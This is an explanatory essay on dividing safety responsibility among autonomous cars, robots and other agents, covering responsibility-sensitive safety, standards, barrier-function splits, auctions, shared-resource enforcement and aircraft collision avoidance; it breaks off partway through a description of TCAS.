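No single car can guarantee that a motorway stays free of collisions, but all the cars together can. Responsibility-sensitive safety therefore gives each car a constraint it can satisfy on its own, which is to always make the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user does this, no collisions occur. So if two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one of them failed to respond properly, and that car is responsible under the model.

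Safety is much easier to check when it means complying with a formula, because compliance can be checked as the car drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a test fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show a fatality rate of one per billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Hasuo describes a car driven by a complicated planner, perhaps a neural network, until the safety condition is about to fail. A simple controller then takes over and makes the proper response, so the safety proof needs to cover only the switch and the simple controller. The proof still applies only to situations for which someone has written a rule, and Hasuo expects that writing a complete set of rules will take an enormous effort.

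An agent can fail to prevent a breach it did not cause. Suppose A and B share a line that can carry 10 units, and they have agreed to draw 5 each, but B draws 8. B caused the overload, but if A can see the load, it can drop to 2 and bring the total back to 10. If A's only limit is "I do not cause an overload", it could keep drawing 5 while the line burns out.

The fifth rule closes part of this gap. When another car fails to respond properly, a car must make an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving over, if one exists. The manoeuvre must prevent a crash if the other car carries on as it is, without breaking the car's duties to anyone else. So under the model, a car is responsible for failing to prevent a crash, but only when it could have done so within the rules.

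Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use a formal logic of obligation to show how much the wording matters. The rule against hitting the car in front can have two readings:

- The car ought to ensure that it does not hit the car in front.
- The car ought to ensure that it does not deliberately bring about such a collision.

If a collision has become unavoidable, the duty to prevent it no longer applies, while the duty not to bring it about still applies but is met whatever the car does. The readings also differ when the outcome is uncertain. Often no action guarantees safety far into the future, so a car would keep breaching the stronger duty, to prevent collisions, through no fault of its own. It could meet the weaker duty, not to bring them about, by taking an action that leaves some chance of avoiding a crash.

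They also criticize checking each neighbour separately, because this ignores crashes between two other cars. A driver who keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind brake too, and a third car may run into it. In their logic, a car that could refrain from helping to cause a crash, but doesn't, has helped to cause it. This is a fair objection to the model as a full account of careful driving, but the collision proof still holds. The third car can hit the second only if it was following too closely or reacted too slowly, so someone else must also have broken the rules.

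Other researchers judge an action by comparing it with a safer one. *CARGO* (2026), which trains groups of cars to drive cooperatively, measures a car's responsibility by how much more its action risks very bad outcomes than a safer reference policy would. By this measure, a car that fails to brake for another car's mistake can still be responsible. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar comparison after a simulated crash. It keeps the other car's path fixed and replaces the tested car's reaction with that of each of three model drivers, since the verdict may depend on which one is used.

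### Who is left exposed

In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian bears the risk when a car's assumption fails. The pedestrian is waiting at a red light while the car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will keep waiting, so it can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If it doesn't have room and hits the pedestrian, the car is not responsible under their model.

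A runner on a residential road has a protected zone that cars must not enter. The paper gives its length as roughly 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, but the half-second delay and 2 m/s² of acceleration and braking it specifies give about 5 metres. If a car pulls across the runner's path beyond the protected distance and the runner fails to stop, the car is not responsible. A runner who needs between 5 and 15 metres to stop is therefore protected only if the car uses the longer figure.

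The model also lets a car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dash out. Without an assumption like this, cars could hardly pass a parked car or pull out of a side road. But children do run into the road, and they have never agreed to any contract about how to behave near traffic.

In another case, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear, although the people in a stationary car may be badly hurt. One car is following another at 30 m/s when the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid the stationary one. Even braking at 10 m/s², the follower needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers often follow more closely than that. The follower was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it, and the leading car broke the rules but was not in the crash.

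They do prove that no such crash happens if everyone complies, even when some road users cannot see each other. The proof starts with road users 10 centimetres apart, who must be able to see each other, and extends to greater distances. It covers views blocked by another road user but does not separately address views blocked by a building.

Not causing a collision is therefore a reasonable limit for deciding fault, but weaker than the limit the public probably has in mind. A fleet could comply perfectly and still hit many people who made ordinary mistakes, so anyone judging it also needs to count the collisions.

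### Who should set the assumed values

If a manufacturer assumes that the car in front will brake more gently, its own cars can follow more closely and travel faster, but others share the danger if the assumption is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values for such assumptions, because those values determine what every driver may assume about every other.

Another reason to set a common b_front is that it also limits how hard a car may brake, even in an evasive manoeuvre. A value of 6 m/s² would prevent a car from braking at 8 m/s² to avoid a child when someone is too close behind. A value of 10 m/s² would allow the harder stop but require longer gaps. If manufacturers chose separately, they could also end up with bounds that don't match, like the agents that put 11 units on the line.

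IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, addressed the problem in IEEE 2846, which came out in April 2022. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Intel contributed responsibility-sensitive safety as the starting point, and an Intel engineer led the working group. The standard lists the assumptions that a car's safety model must consider in common situations. When the car is following another vehicle, for example, the model must include a limit on how hard that vehicle will brake. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

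This definition leaves a lot to judgement. The overview lists published maximum speeds for pedestrians of 1.8 m/s walking, 4 m/s jogging and 12.4 m/s running across a junction, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard sets only a minimum list, which regulators or manufacturers are expected to refine. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) takes numerical bounds for four of its situations from recorded behaviour. Data can show how often people exceed a bound, but someone still has to decide what frequency is acceptable.

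IEEE's working group has since published IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to applying the standard that covers how to choose and validate the values. IEEE has also approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which the working group lists as awaiting publication. The standard does not cover errors in the car's perception and offers no guarantee that the whole system is safe.

When IEEE wrote its overview in January 2022, it knew of only two such numerical assumptions in regulation. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 114-metre gap in the table. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

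That regulation, UN R157, also measures automated cars against a competent and careful driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios* mainly uses a different model of this driver, which brakes gradually as danger increases, and adds responsibility-sensitive safety as a supplementary check. Researchers are still extending the Mobileye model. For instance, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on remote computers. So far, the Mobileye model has influenced standards mainly through its practice of writing assumptions down, rather than through its formula.

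### Learning how much care drivers take

Instead of setting the assumptions by rule, researchers can estimate from recordings how drivers actually share the work of avoiding each other. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, do this with a control barrier function h. For two cars, the condition on car i is

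(effect of car i's control on dh/dt) + ½·(drift + α·h) ≥ γᵢ

The drift is how h would change without any control. If γᵢ is zero, the cars share the work equally, and if it is positive, car i does more. As long as the γs sum to at least zero, adding the two cars' conditions gives the ordinary barrier condition. One car can therefore do less only if the other makes up the difference.

They trained a neural network to estimate γ from recordings of traffic in Boston. It is hard to tell from such data whether a driver slowed down by necessity or by choice, so the training method favours the largest values of γ that still fit the recorded driving. Under the resulting model, a car behind another is expected to take more care than the one in front, and a car waiting at a junction is expected to take more care than one already crossing.

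They then used the estimates in a safety filter and compared it with two others in 120 simulated 10-second scenarios. They deliberately set the planner behind the filter to accelerate too much.

| | Worst case | Equal split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the condition | 44% | 8% | 10% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
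| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned shares matched worst-case play on safety and avoided almost all of its loss of progress. But over 120 runs, these percentages amount to one violation for the learned shares and three for an equal split, too few to establish that the learned shares are safer. The 44% figure is more informative because it means people routinely drive in ways that worst-case play rules out.

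*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) describes a model that predicts a range of possible shares of responsibility instead of a single one. At a junction, an arriving driver may slow down for the car already there or speed up to get ahead, and an average of the two would describe neither. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction includes both possibilities while a car is still approaching, then gradually shifts towards that car yielding to the one that arrived first.

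Nobody can observe a driver's share of responsibility directly, so Remy and colleagues test the model by how well it predicts movement. When they assumed that every driver does what they want, their one-second predictions missed by more than a metre 49% of the time. Versions of the responsibility model missed 9% to 10% of the time. A network that predicted the controls directly missed 1.3% of the time, so the reason to estimate shares is that they are easier to interpret. The test used five minutes of data from one junction, where most cars were moving at a steady speed. Two versions of the model gave every car the same share.

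These models describe what drivers do, which may not be what they should do. If drivers in one city often don't yield to cyclists, a model trained on their driving will predict that they won't. That prediction is useful for anticipating those drivers, but their behavior is a poor standard for how a self-driving car itself should drive.

### Half the correction each

Robots often split the work of avoiding a collision equally, without learning how to divide it. If two robots approach head-on and each moves far enough aside to avoid the collision by itself, together they make twice the correction needed. Each then sees a clear path, turns back, and finds the other in the way again, like two people dodging in a corridor. Reciprocal collision avoidance prevents this by having each robot make half the change in velocity that would avoid the collision.

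Say the robots are 10 metres apart, each moving at 1 m/s, and need to be 1 metre apart sideways when they pass in 5 seconds. Together they have to separate at 0.2 m/s, so each moves aside at 0.1 m/s. If B carries straight on and A never revises its plan, they will be only half a metre apart when they meet and will collide.

In practice, at each update A uses the current velocities to work out how much correction is still needed, and makes half of it. If A updates once a second and B never moves aside, A's sideways speed rises from 0.10 m/s to 0.16, 0.20, 0.24 and finally 0.27. They pass 97 centimetres apart, and more frequent updates would bring the gap closer to a metre. But if B comes round a corner when it is only a second away, A gets one update and moves only half a metre aside.

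With a barrier function that is split equally, by contrast, A's share does not grow when B fails to do its own. In the worst-case filter example, where two boats must stay 15 metres apart, each boat may now use up half of the permitted fall in h.

| Separation | A's highest forward speed, worst case | A's highest forward speed, equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 m/s (full speed) | 2 m/s (full speed) |
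| 18 m | 0.75 m/s | 1.38 m/s |
| 16 m | must reverse at 1.03 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 15 m | must reverse at 2 m/s | must stop |

If both boats comply, they can get no closer than 15 metres. If B ignores the rule and keeps coming at 2 m/s, A stops by the time they are 15 metres apart, then has to reverse faster as the gap shrinks. It matches B's speed only as the gap nears 11.5 metres. If B comes at 1 m/s, the gap settles at about 13.1 metres.

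These figures apply if A can change speed instantly and has clear water behind it. A designer who expects some partners to make no correction could set the limit at 20 metres to protect a true minimum of 15. With B approaching at 2 m/s, the gap would then settle at about 16.4 metres, but A would have to keep the larger distance from cooperative boats too.

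## Agreeing who carries how much of the burden

On the ten-unit line, A and B can agree on a split before either draws anything, instead of guessing what the other will do. Each wants 7 units, so together they have to give up 4, and they can divide that shortfall in many ways that keep the line safe.

### Equilibrium and price

A joint action is a generalised Nash equilibrium if it stays within the limit and no agent can gain by changing only its own action without exceeding the limit. Suppose A draws 6 and B draws 4. A would like a seventh unit, but taking it would overload the line, and drawing less would leave A worse off. B is in the same position, so 6 and 4 is an equilibrium. So is every other split that adds up to 10 with neither agent above 7, from 3 and 7 to 7 and 3. A split of 5 and 4 is not, because either agent could take the spare unit. The equilibrium condition therefore rules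 out leaving spare capacity unused, but it doesn't determine how the agents share the shortage.

A variational equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium in which all agents face the same price for using up the limit. To find it, we need to know how much each agent minds going short. Suppose A loses ½(7 − a)² points when it draws a units, and B loses ½(7 − b)² points when it draws b. A further unit is then worth 7 − a points to A and 7 − b points to B. At a common price λ, each agent draws until a further unit is worth exactly the price:

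7 − a = λ  and  7 − b = λ  and  a + b = 10

In the solution, A and B each draw 5 units at a price of 2 points per unit. If A drew 6 and B drew 4, a further unit would be worth 1 point to A and 3 to B, so they would face different prices.

The split is equal only because the agents' preferences are the same. If going short hurts A twice as much as B, the same calculation gives A 5.67 units and B 4.33. The answer also depends on each unit being worth less than the one before. If every unit up to the seventh were worth 1 point, a price of 1 would fit all the splits from 3 and 7 to 7 and 3, and the agents would still have to choose among them. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) rules this out with a condition called strong monotonicity. On the line, the condition requires the value of a further unit to keep falling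 at some minimum rate, which ensures that there is exactly one variational equilibrium.

Their agents can find it without knowing one another's preferences. In each round, an agent sees only its own cost and how far the total is over or under the limit. It varies its action at random to estimate which changes would lower its cost, including the price for using the limit. That price rises when the total is over the limit and falls when it is under. The method is slow, because the proven bound on the error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about 4 times as many if agents can observe a second cost value in each round.

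A bigger problem for safety is that the agents can overload the line before the price settles. In a simplified version, suppose the price starts at 0 and rises by a quarter of a point for each unit above the line's limit of 10. Both agents first draw 7 units, so the total is 14 and the price rises to 1. They then draw 6 each, then 5.5, and the total approaches 10 from above, so they overload the line in every round. If the price starts at 7 points instead, it falls, and the total climbs from 0 to 5 to 7.5 and approaches 10 from below. But if the price also moves three times as fast, it drops to zero after one round, and both agents draw 7 and overload the line.

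Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's method keeps agents within their private limits while they learn, but it enforces the shared limit only through a price, so they may exceed it while learning. That may be acceptable for a budget or a busy road. For a power line that must never overload, the agents should exchange proposed power draws until the price settles before switching anything on.

### Dividing a barrier condition

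Two robots can divide the effort of meeting a barrier condition, which limits how fast their safety margin h may fall, in any proportion, as long as their shares together cover the whole requirement. An equal split requires as much of a heavy, slow robot as of a nimble one.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, divide the burden in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration. They tested this with three small robots that could accelerate at 2 m/s² and a larger one limited to 0.5 m/s². When a small robot meets the large one, it carries 2/2.5, or 80%, of the burden. In a test where the four robots swapped corners of a rectangle, the small ones turned aside while the large one drove through the middle, and all four reached their destinations.

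A robot can estimate how hard its neighbour can accelerate without being told. It can start from a low estimate and raise it only when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder than that. While the estimate is too low, the robot takes on more than its proportional share of the burden. Wang and colleagues prove that two robots stay safe as long as neither overestimates the other.

The paper also proves that robots can safely use different values of the constant that sets how quickly they may use up the margin. A robot with a large value heads straight for its goal while one with a smaller value goes around it, so a designer can give some robots priority, as ambulances have in traffic. The paper leaves two problems open. Robots with conflicting goals sometimes block each other indefinitely, and a robot in a crowd can still be unable to meet all its conditions at once.

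### A split that both robots can deliver

Suppose two robots need 6 m/s² of braking between them. Robot 1 can supply up to 5 and robot 2 up to 2, so together they have enough. The table shows three ways to divide the braking. A negative figure for spare braking means the robot cannot deliver its share.

| Division | Robot 1 brakes at | Robot 2 brakes at | Robot 1's spare braking | Robot 2's spare braking |
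|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| In proportion to ability | 4.29 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Largest possible minimum spare | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robots split the braking equally, robot 2 brakes as hard as it can and the pair still falls 1 m/s² short, even though robot 1 could brake harder. Splitting the braking in proportion to each robot's ability always works for a single pair if the two together can brake hard enough.

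Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, calculate the whole range of workable shares. If the pair needs D and the robots can supply m₁ and m₂, robot 1's share must satisfy

1 − m₂/D ≤ share ≤ m₁/D

and must also lie between 0 and 1. Here the range runs from 67% to 83%. If the pair needed 8 m/s², robot 1 would have to take at least 75% but could take no more than 62.5%, so no split would work.

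Their method first gives more of the work to the robot that can more easily return to its intended motion. If the resulting share falls outside the workable range, the method moves it to the nearest end of that range. They simulated 50 runs with 30 robots of five types, including car-like robots and some that could only drive forwards. The table gives the percentage of control steps at which a robot had no action that met all its conditions.

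| Division | All robots | Forward-only robots |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.48% | 13.47% |
| By ability | 2.29% | 8.86% |
| By ability, kept within the workable range | 1.92% | 6.62% |

Most of the improvement came from the robots with the most restricted movement. With the full method, 90% of robots reached their goals in the time allowed. Only about 1% did so with a worst-case filter, because most of them froze. But moving more freely also led robots using the full method to come closer than the required separation more often, about five times per run compared with 1.4 for the better of two worst-case versions. The incursions averaged under 2 centimetres.

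### Robots with several neighbours

A split that works for every pair can still fail for a group. For example, three robots in a row can each accelerate at up to 4 m/s² in either direction, and each neighbouring pair needs 3 m/s² of separating acceleration. Whether the burden is split equally or by ability, each robot in a pair must supply 1.5 m/s². The middle robot would then have to accelerate away from both neighbours at once, which is impossible. Both pairs can still get the separation they need if the outer robots supply 3 m/s² each and the middle one does nothing.

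*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) finds divisions like this one with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. For each robot and each condition it helps to meet, the margin is what the robot delivers minus its share. The program sets shares and actions together to make the smallest margin, t, as large as possible. For the two robots that need 6 m/s², it gives the last row of the table, with t = 0.5. For the three in a row, t is 0, so a workable split exists but leaves nothing spare. If t is negative, no split works, and the program's actions minimize the largest shortfall.

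They also have an exact test of whether any joint action is safe. It gives each condition a weight and compares the weighted total of what the conditions require with the most that all the robots could supply towards it. A safe joint action exists exactly when the requirement doesn't exceed the supply for any set of weights. Suppose the outer robots in the row could manage only 2 m/s² each. Either pair, considered alone, could reach 3 m/s², because the middle robot could contribute up to 4. But the two conditions can't be met together. If they are weighted equally, the average requirement is 3, while the outer robots supply an average of at most 2 and the middle robot's contributions cancel out.

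Sometimes a safe joint action exists even though no split of the burden works. Suppose the left robot can accelerate at only 2 m/s² and the right robot at 6. The middle robot can accelerate to the right at 1, which gives the left pair the 3 it needs, and the right robot can accelerate away at 4, which leaves the right pair with 3. But the middle robot then makes things worse for the right pair, so its share there is negative, which Sah and Keshavan's scheme does not permit. Dividing the work into separate duties therefore rules out a solution that a single controller could have used.

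They compared the divisions in simulations with 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. Each vehicle could accelerate only in the direction it was facing. They ran 160 tasks with identical vehicles and 160 with vehicles of different strengths.

| Division | Steps with no permitted action, identical vehicles | Steps with no permitted action, mixed vehicles | Unsafe runs out of 160, mixed vehicles |
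|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.4% | 51.0% | 118 |
| By ability | 48.2% | 49.2% | 121 |
| Linear program at every step | 6.0% | 6.2% | 24 |

A single controller for all the vehicles had no permitted action in 6.8% of steps with identical vehicles and 5.6% with mixed ones, so the linear program recovered nearly everything that the fixed splits had lost. Taking the vehicles' ability into account barely helped. Kim and colleagues' robots had more space and differed much more in how they could move, which may explain why their results look inconsistent with this one. In a tight crowd, a stronger motor doesn't solve a robot's main difficulty, which is that its neighbours need it to go in different directions.

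The exact test also identifies which pair of vehicles is causing a conflict. In 52 cases where the vehicles had no safe joint action, relaxing the condition for the identified pair made a safe joint action possible 94% of the time. Relaxing it for the closest pair, the most obvious candidate, worked about 5% of the time.

These gains depend on a computer that knows every vehicle's position and speed and sends out new shares 50 times a second. The test also covers only the present moment. A group can have a workable split now and none a second later, which is how 24 runs still became unsafe. Sah and Keshavan have not yet tried the method on real robots.

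### Giving the whole job to one agent

Instead of sharing each condition, a pair can make one agent responsible for all of it. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, choose that agent by auction:

1. Each agent works out the smallest change to its planned acceleration that would satisfy the condition.
2. It bids the square of that change, or infinity if the change is beyond its physical limits.
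3. The lower bidder takes on the condition, unless it already has as many as it may hold.
4. If both bids are infinite, both agents enforce the condition until one of them can manage it.

Each agent bids the square of the change in acceleration that the job would require of it, and the lowest bidder takes the job. An agent that must change its acceleration by 1 m/s² bids 1, and one that must change by 3 m/s² bids 9. Each agent then has fewer conditions to satisfy at once. But suppose the job requires braking at 6 m/s², and two robots can brake at 5 and 2 m/s². Both would bid infinity if they expected no help, even though they could do the job together.

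Bids also depend on what each agent expects of the other. Where a communication link exists, Autenrieb and Spiller assume that the neighbour will accelerate away as hard as the bidder, but an agent that loses the auction has no duty to accelerate at all. If the winner supplies half the separation and the loser carries on as planned, the agents get only half the separation they need. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026), which they later wrote with two colleagues, avoids this problem in its safety proof by requiring that the responsible agent never expect more help than it gets.

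The 2025 paper demonstrates the auction with 3, 8 and 20 simulated agents but does not compare it with other ways of dividing the work. The 2026 paper replaces the auction with a central optimization that assigns every condition to at least one agent at the lowest total cost. With this method, 100 simulated agents crossing a square all reached their goals in 7.5 seconds. When both agents in every pair reacted to each other, they took 22.6 seconds because they kept swerving unnecessarily.

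That is a large saving, but Autenrieb and colleagues ignored limits on acceleration in this test, and their proof assumes that every agent can carry out whatever it is assigned. In a crowd, this assumption is the most likely to fail. The optimization is also simpler than it sounds, because nothing in it links one pair to another. The assignment with the smallest total burden gives each condition to whichever agent in the pair would be less burdened by it, as the auction would if agents could hold any number of conditions. The time saved therefore comes from having one agent react instead of two.

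### Unequal shares by choice

Designers may want unequal shares even among identical agents. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, give each agent a score θ, which is higher for more altruistic agents, and let agent 1 use up this fraction of the permitted fall in h:

ω₁ = cos²( 90° × θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂) )

With scores of 1 and 2, the angles are 30° and 60°, so the more selfish agent gets 75% of the freedom to approach and the other gets 25%. The two angles add up to 90° whatever the scores, so the fractions add up to 1 and the barrier condition holds.

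Unequal shares also help prevent standoffs. When two simulated cars with equal scores reached a merging point together, each blocked the other, whether both were selfish or both altruistic. With different scores, the more selfish car went first. In another simulation, six agents swapping places across a circle took 620 time steps with equal shares and 415 when each selfish agent swapped with an altruistic one. The altruistic agents travelled about twice as far as the selfish ones while the jam cleared.

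In Lyu and colleagues' scheme, the scores are fixed. Butler and colleagues let an agent's generosity depend on how much danger its neighbour is in. They adapt Hamilton's rule from biology, under which an animal's sacrifice for a relative can spread through evolution if the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is at least the cost. For agents, relatedness becomes relative importance:

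r = w_neighbour / w_own, where w = η / h

Here h is an agent's safety margin and η is a weight that the designer sets. If A has a margin of 0.4, its neighbour has a margin of 0.1 and their weights are equal, r is 0.4/0.1 = 4. A may then take an action that lowers its own safety condition by up to 4 points for every point it adds to its neighbour's.

The rule adds to the ordinary safety conditions. An agent can accept more risk by moving closer to its own boundary, but it may not cross it. In a simulation of two agents on a track, Butler and colleagues gave one agent a weight of 1 and the other 1,000. The less critical agent's actions left the critical one with a wider range of safe choices, and both stayed within their boundaries. They prove this benefit for an agent far more important than all those around it, but the proof does not establish what happens when several agents are in serious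 danger at once. An agent could also abuse the rule by reporting a smaller margin than it has so that its neighbours make way.

### When the agents have different owners

Robots in a single fleet have no reason to misreport their margins, and one designer can make them all keep to their shares. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes how this changes for AI agents built on language models. One organisation may govern every agent in a system, several may put their agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure where no one is in charge. With each step, the organisation that deployed an agent can apply fewer of the controls itself.

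Suppose A proposes to draw 6 units and leave 4 for B. If each expects the other to follow the plan, neither can do better within the limit. So even without a binding contract, the agents can use messages to choose among the many equilibria.

The message cannot make B respect the limit. With the preferences used earlier, B gains 4.5 points by drawing 7 units instead of 4, which raises the total draw to 13. B will keep to the plan only if it expects to lose more than 4.5 points from the overload. If a line failure would cause a loss of 9 points in all, but B's owner would bear only 3 of them, B still gains by breaking the plan.

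People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep agreements because they fear retaliation. On the line, A has no safe way to retaliate. Suppose they have agreed on 5 units each and B starts drawing 7. If A keeps drawing 5, the line overloads. If A puts the limit first, it drops to 3, and B keeps the extra 2 units. The new split is also an equilibrium, so A has no reason to change it within the limit. An agent known to always yield for safety therefore gives others a reason to take more. A's owner would need another way to pressure B, such as refusing to do business with it elsewhere.

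A commitment is credible when breaking it is impossible or would leave the party that made it worse off, and the other side can check this. B's owner could fit a circuit breaker that trips at 5 units and let A's owner inspect it. B could also leave a deposit with a third party that reads the meter and keeps the money if B exceeds its share. But B could also use commitment aggressively. If B shows that its equipment is locked at 7 units, A's only safe response is to draw 3 or less. The two owners would do better to agree on the split first and then lock both sides at the same time.

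### Lost messages and false reports

An honest agreement can still fail if one side misses a message. Suppose A and B share a limit of 10, are drawing 5 each, and agree to change to 6 and 4. If A increases its draw as soon as it has sent the proposal, and the message never arrives, the total is 11. To stay within the limit, B should reduce first and then confirm, and A should increase only after the confirmation arrives. If the confirmation gets lost, they draw 5 and 4 and waste one unit.

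B also needs a way to get its unit back if the link fails later. They can give the new split an expiry time, say three o'clock. A must cut its draw back to 5 units by then whether or not it hears from B, and B waits another minute before increasing its draw, in case their clocks differ.

Shares that change many times a second have a similar weakness. Sah and Keshavan prove that robots may use a new division at every step, as long as the shares add up to the whole. Suppose two robots must supply a total of 6 m/s² and have been splitting it equally. A new message then tells robot 1 to supply 4.5 and robot 2 to supply 1.5. If only robot 2 receives it, robot 1 still supplies 3, and the total is 1.5 short even though both robots have done what they were last told. In an auction, the danger is that each agent believes the other has won. It is safer for each agent to treat itself as responsible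 until its neighbour confirms that it has taken the job.

How much damage a lie does depends on what it is about:

- **Needs.** If A claims to want 9 units when it wants 7, the common-price calculation gives it 6 units instead of 5. B loses one unit, but the line stays safe. If B tells the same lie, they are back to 5 each.
- **Ability.** When 6 m/s² is needed and robot 2 claims to brake at 4 when it can only manage 2, a proportional split assigns it 2.67. The pair then falls 0.67 short, although honest reports would have produced a workable split. If robot 2 claims only 1, the condition holds, but robot 1 has to brake at its full 5.
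- **Intentions.** If B promises to keep to its share and doesn't, the line can overload.

Wang and colleagues' estimates help guard against exaggerated ability, because a robot counts only the acceleration it has observed. But a neighbour that can brake hard won't necessarily do so when needed.

In the auction, a selfish agent would lie differently, by bidding too high, because the lower bidder does the work and gets nothing for it. Paying the winner the amount of the higher bid removes this incentive. If A would lose 3 points by avoiding a collision and B would lose 5, A does the work, receives 5 and comes out 2 ahead. A has no reason to bid anything but 3, because a higher bid could only lose it a job that pays more than 3, and a lower bid could only win it one that pays less. The payment has to come from a third party, because a loser that had to pay its own bid would have a reason to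 bid too low.

### Enforcement from outside

Some owners will tell their agents to respect a shared resource, and others won't. For example, suppose a fishery has 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each year's catch grows by a quarter, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can each take 4 tonnes a year indefinitely, because the remaining 80 tonnes grow back to 100. The owners of four boats tell their agents to protect the stock, but the fifth boat takes 12 tonnes a year.

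| What the four restrained boats do | Catch of each per year | Fifth boat's catch per year | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to their fair share | 4 tonnes | 12 tonnes | Runs out in the sixth year |
| Cut back to save the stock | 2 tonnes | 12 tonnes | Recovers to 100 tonnes every year |
| Copy the fifth boat | 12 tonnes | 12 tonnes | Runs out in the second year |

The four boats can save the stock only by giving up half of their catch to the boat that ignores the limit. If a second boat ignored the limit, even that would fail, because the two would take 24 tonnes, more than the stock can replace. Better instructions for the restrained boats cannot solve this, because the limit has to bind the others as well. Someone with power over all the boats has to enforce it.

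That enforcer must be able to measure each boat's catch and make cheating unprofitable. The fifth boat gains 8 tonnes a year by exceeding its share. If inspectors catch it in one year out of four, the fine must exceed the value of 32 tonnes of fish. A fine can work here because the stock takes years to run out, so there is time to catch the offender and for the others to recover.

A power line can fail within minutes, and a fine paid afterwards won't restore it, so the enforcer needs equipment that prevents the breach, such as a breaker on each connection. Two breakers set at 5 units keep the line safe whatever A and B have promised each other, but they waste capacity when one agent needs less than its share. If the line's operator can adjust the breakers remotely, it can lower B's to 3 units, confirm the change, and then raise A's to 7.

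## Deferring to a rule, another agent or a person

Once the line's operator sets both breakers, A and B no longer choose how much to draw. An agent that defers does not have to predict the others or bargain with them, but it still has to know who decides, how long it can wait and what to do in the meantime.

### Four ways to hand over the decision

| A defers to | What A must know | How long A can wait | What A does meanwhile |
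|---|---|---|---|
| A priority rule | Who ranks higher, and what that agent is doing | Until the other has passed or settled | Uses only what the other could never need |
| A better-placed agent | Which agent that is, and that it has taken the job | Until A's own last chance to act | Avoids moves it could not undo |
| A central coordinator | The latest instruction and when it expires | Until it expires | Keeps to that instruction |
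| A person | That someone has received the question | As long as its fallback state lasts | Holds that state, or does work that does not depend on the answer |

A priority rule is usually the fastest because nobody has to send a message. If the rule puts B first on the ten-unit line, A can still draw 2 units while it waits for B to settle, since B's equipment cannot draw more than 8. An agent with priority must still watch the others. Under responsibility-sensitive safety, for example, even a car with right of way must brake, if it can, for someone stuck in its path.

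A better-placed agent can see or do something that A cannot. For example, a delivery robot behind a parked van might wait for a robot across the street to report that the road is clear. The report needs a timestamp because it may be wrong a few seconds later. The robots must also agree on which of them is watching the road, or each may leave it to the other.

A coordinator can balance the agents' needs, as grid operators do when they instruct batteries to charge or stop. This can fail when an agent loses contact with the coordinator. Suppose a line can carry 10 units, and the coordinator has given 7 to A and 3 to B. If B's link fails and B goes back to an equal share of 5 while A is still drawing 7, the line overloads.

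A person can judge situations that no rule covers, but usually answers slowly and can deal with only a few agents at a time.

### How two airliners avoid each other

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. As a last defence, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required it since 1994 on turbine-engined civilian aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers. An FAA booklet on the aviation safety site SKYbrary explains how it works. Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet are closing head-on at 900 knots:

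1. Each aircraft's TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, about once a second when they are close. The replies give their distance and height. It can do this reliably out to 14 nautical miles, which leaves 56 seconds at this speed.
2. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. At 48 seconds, if the aircraft are also close in height or soon will be, it calls out "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not change course yet.
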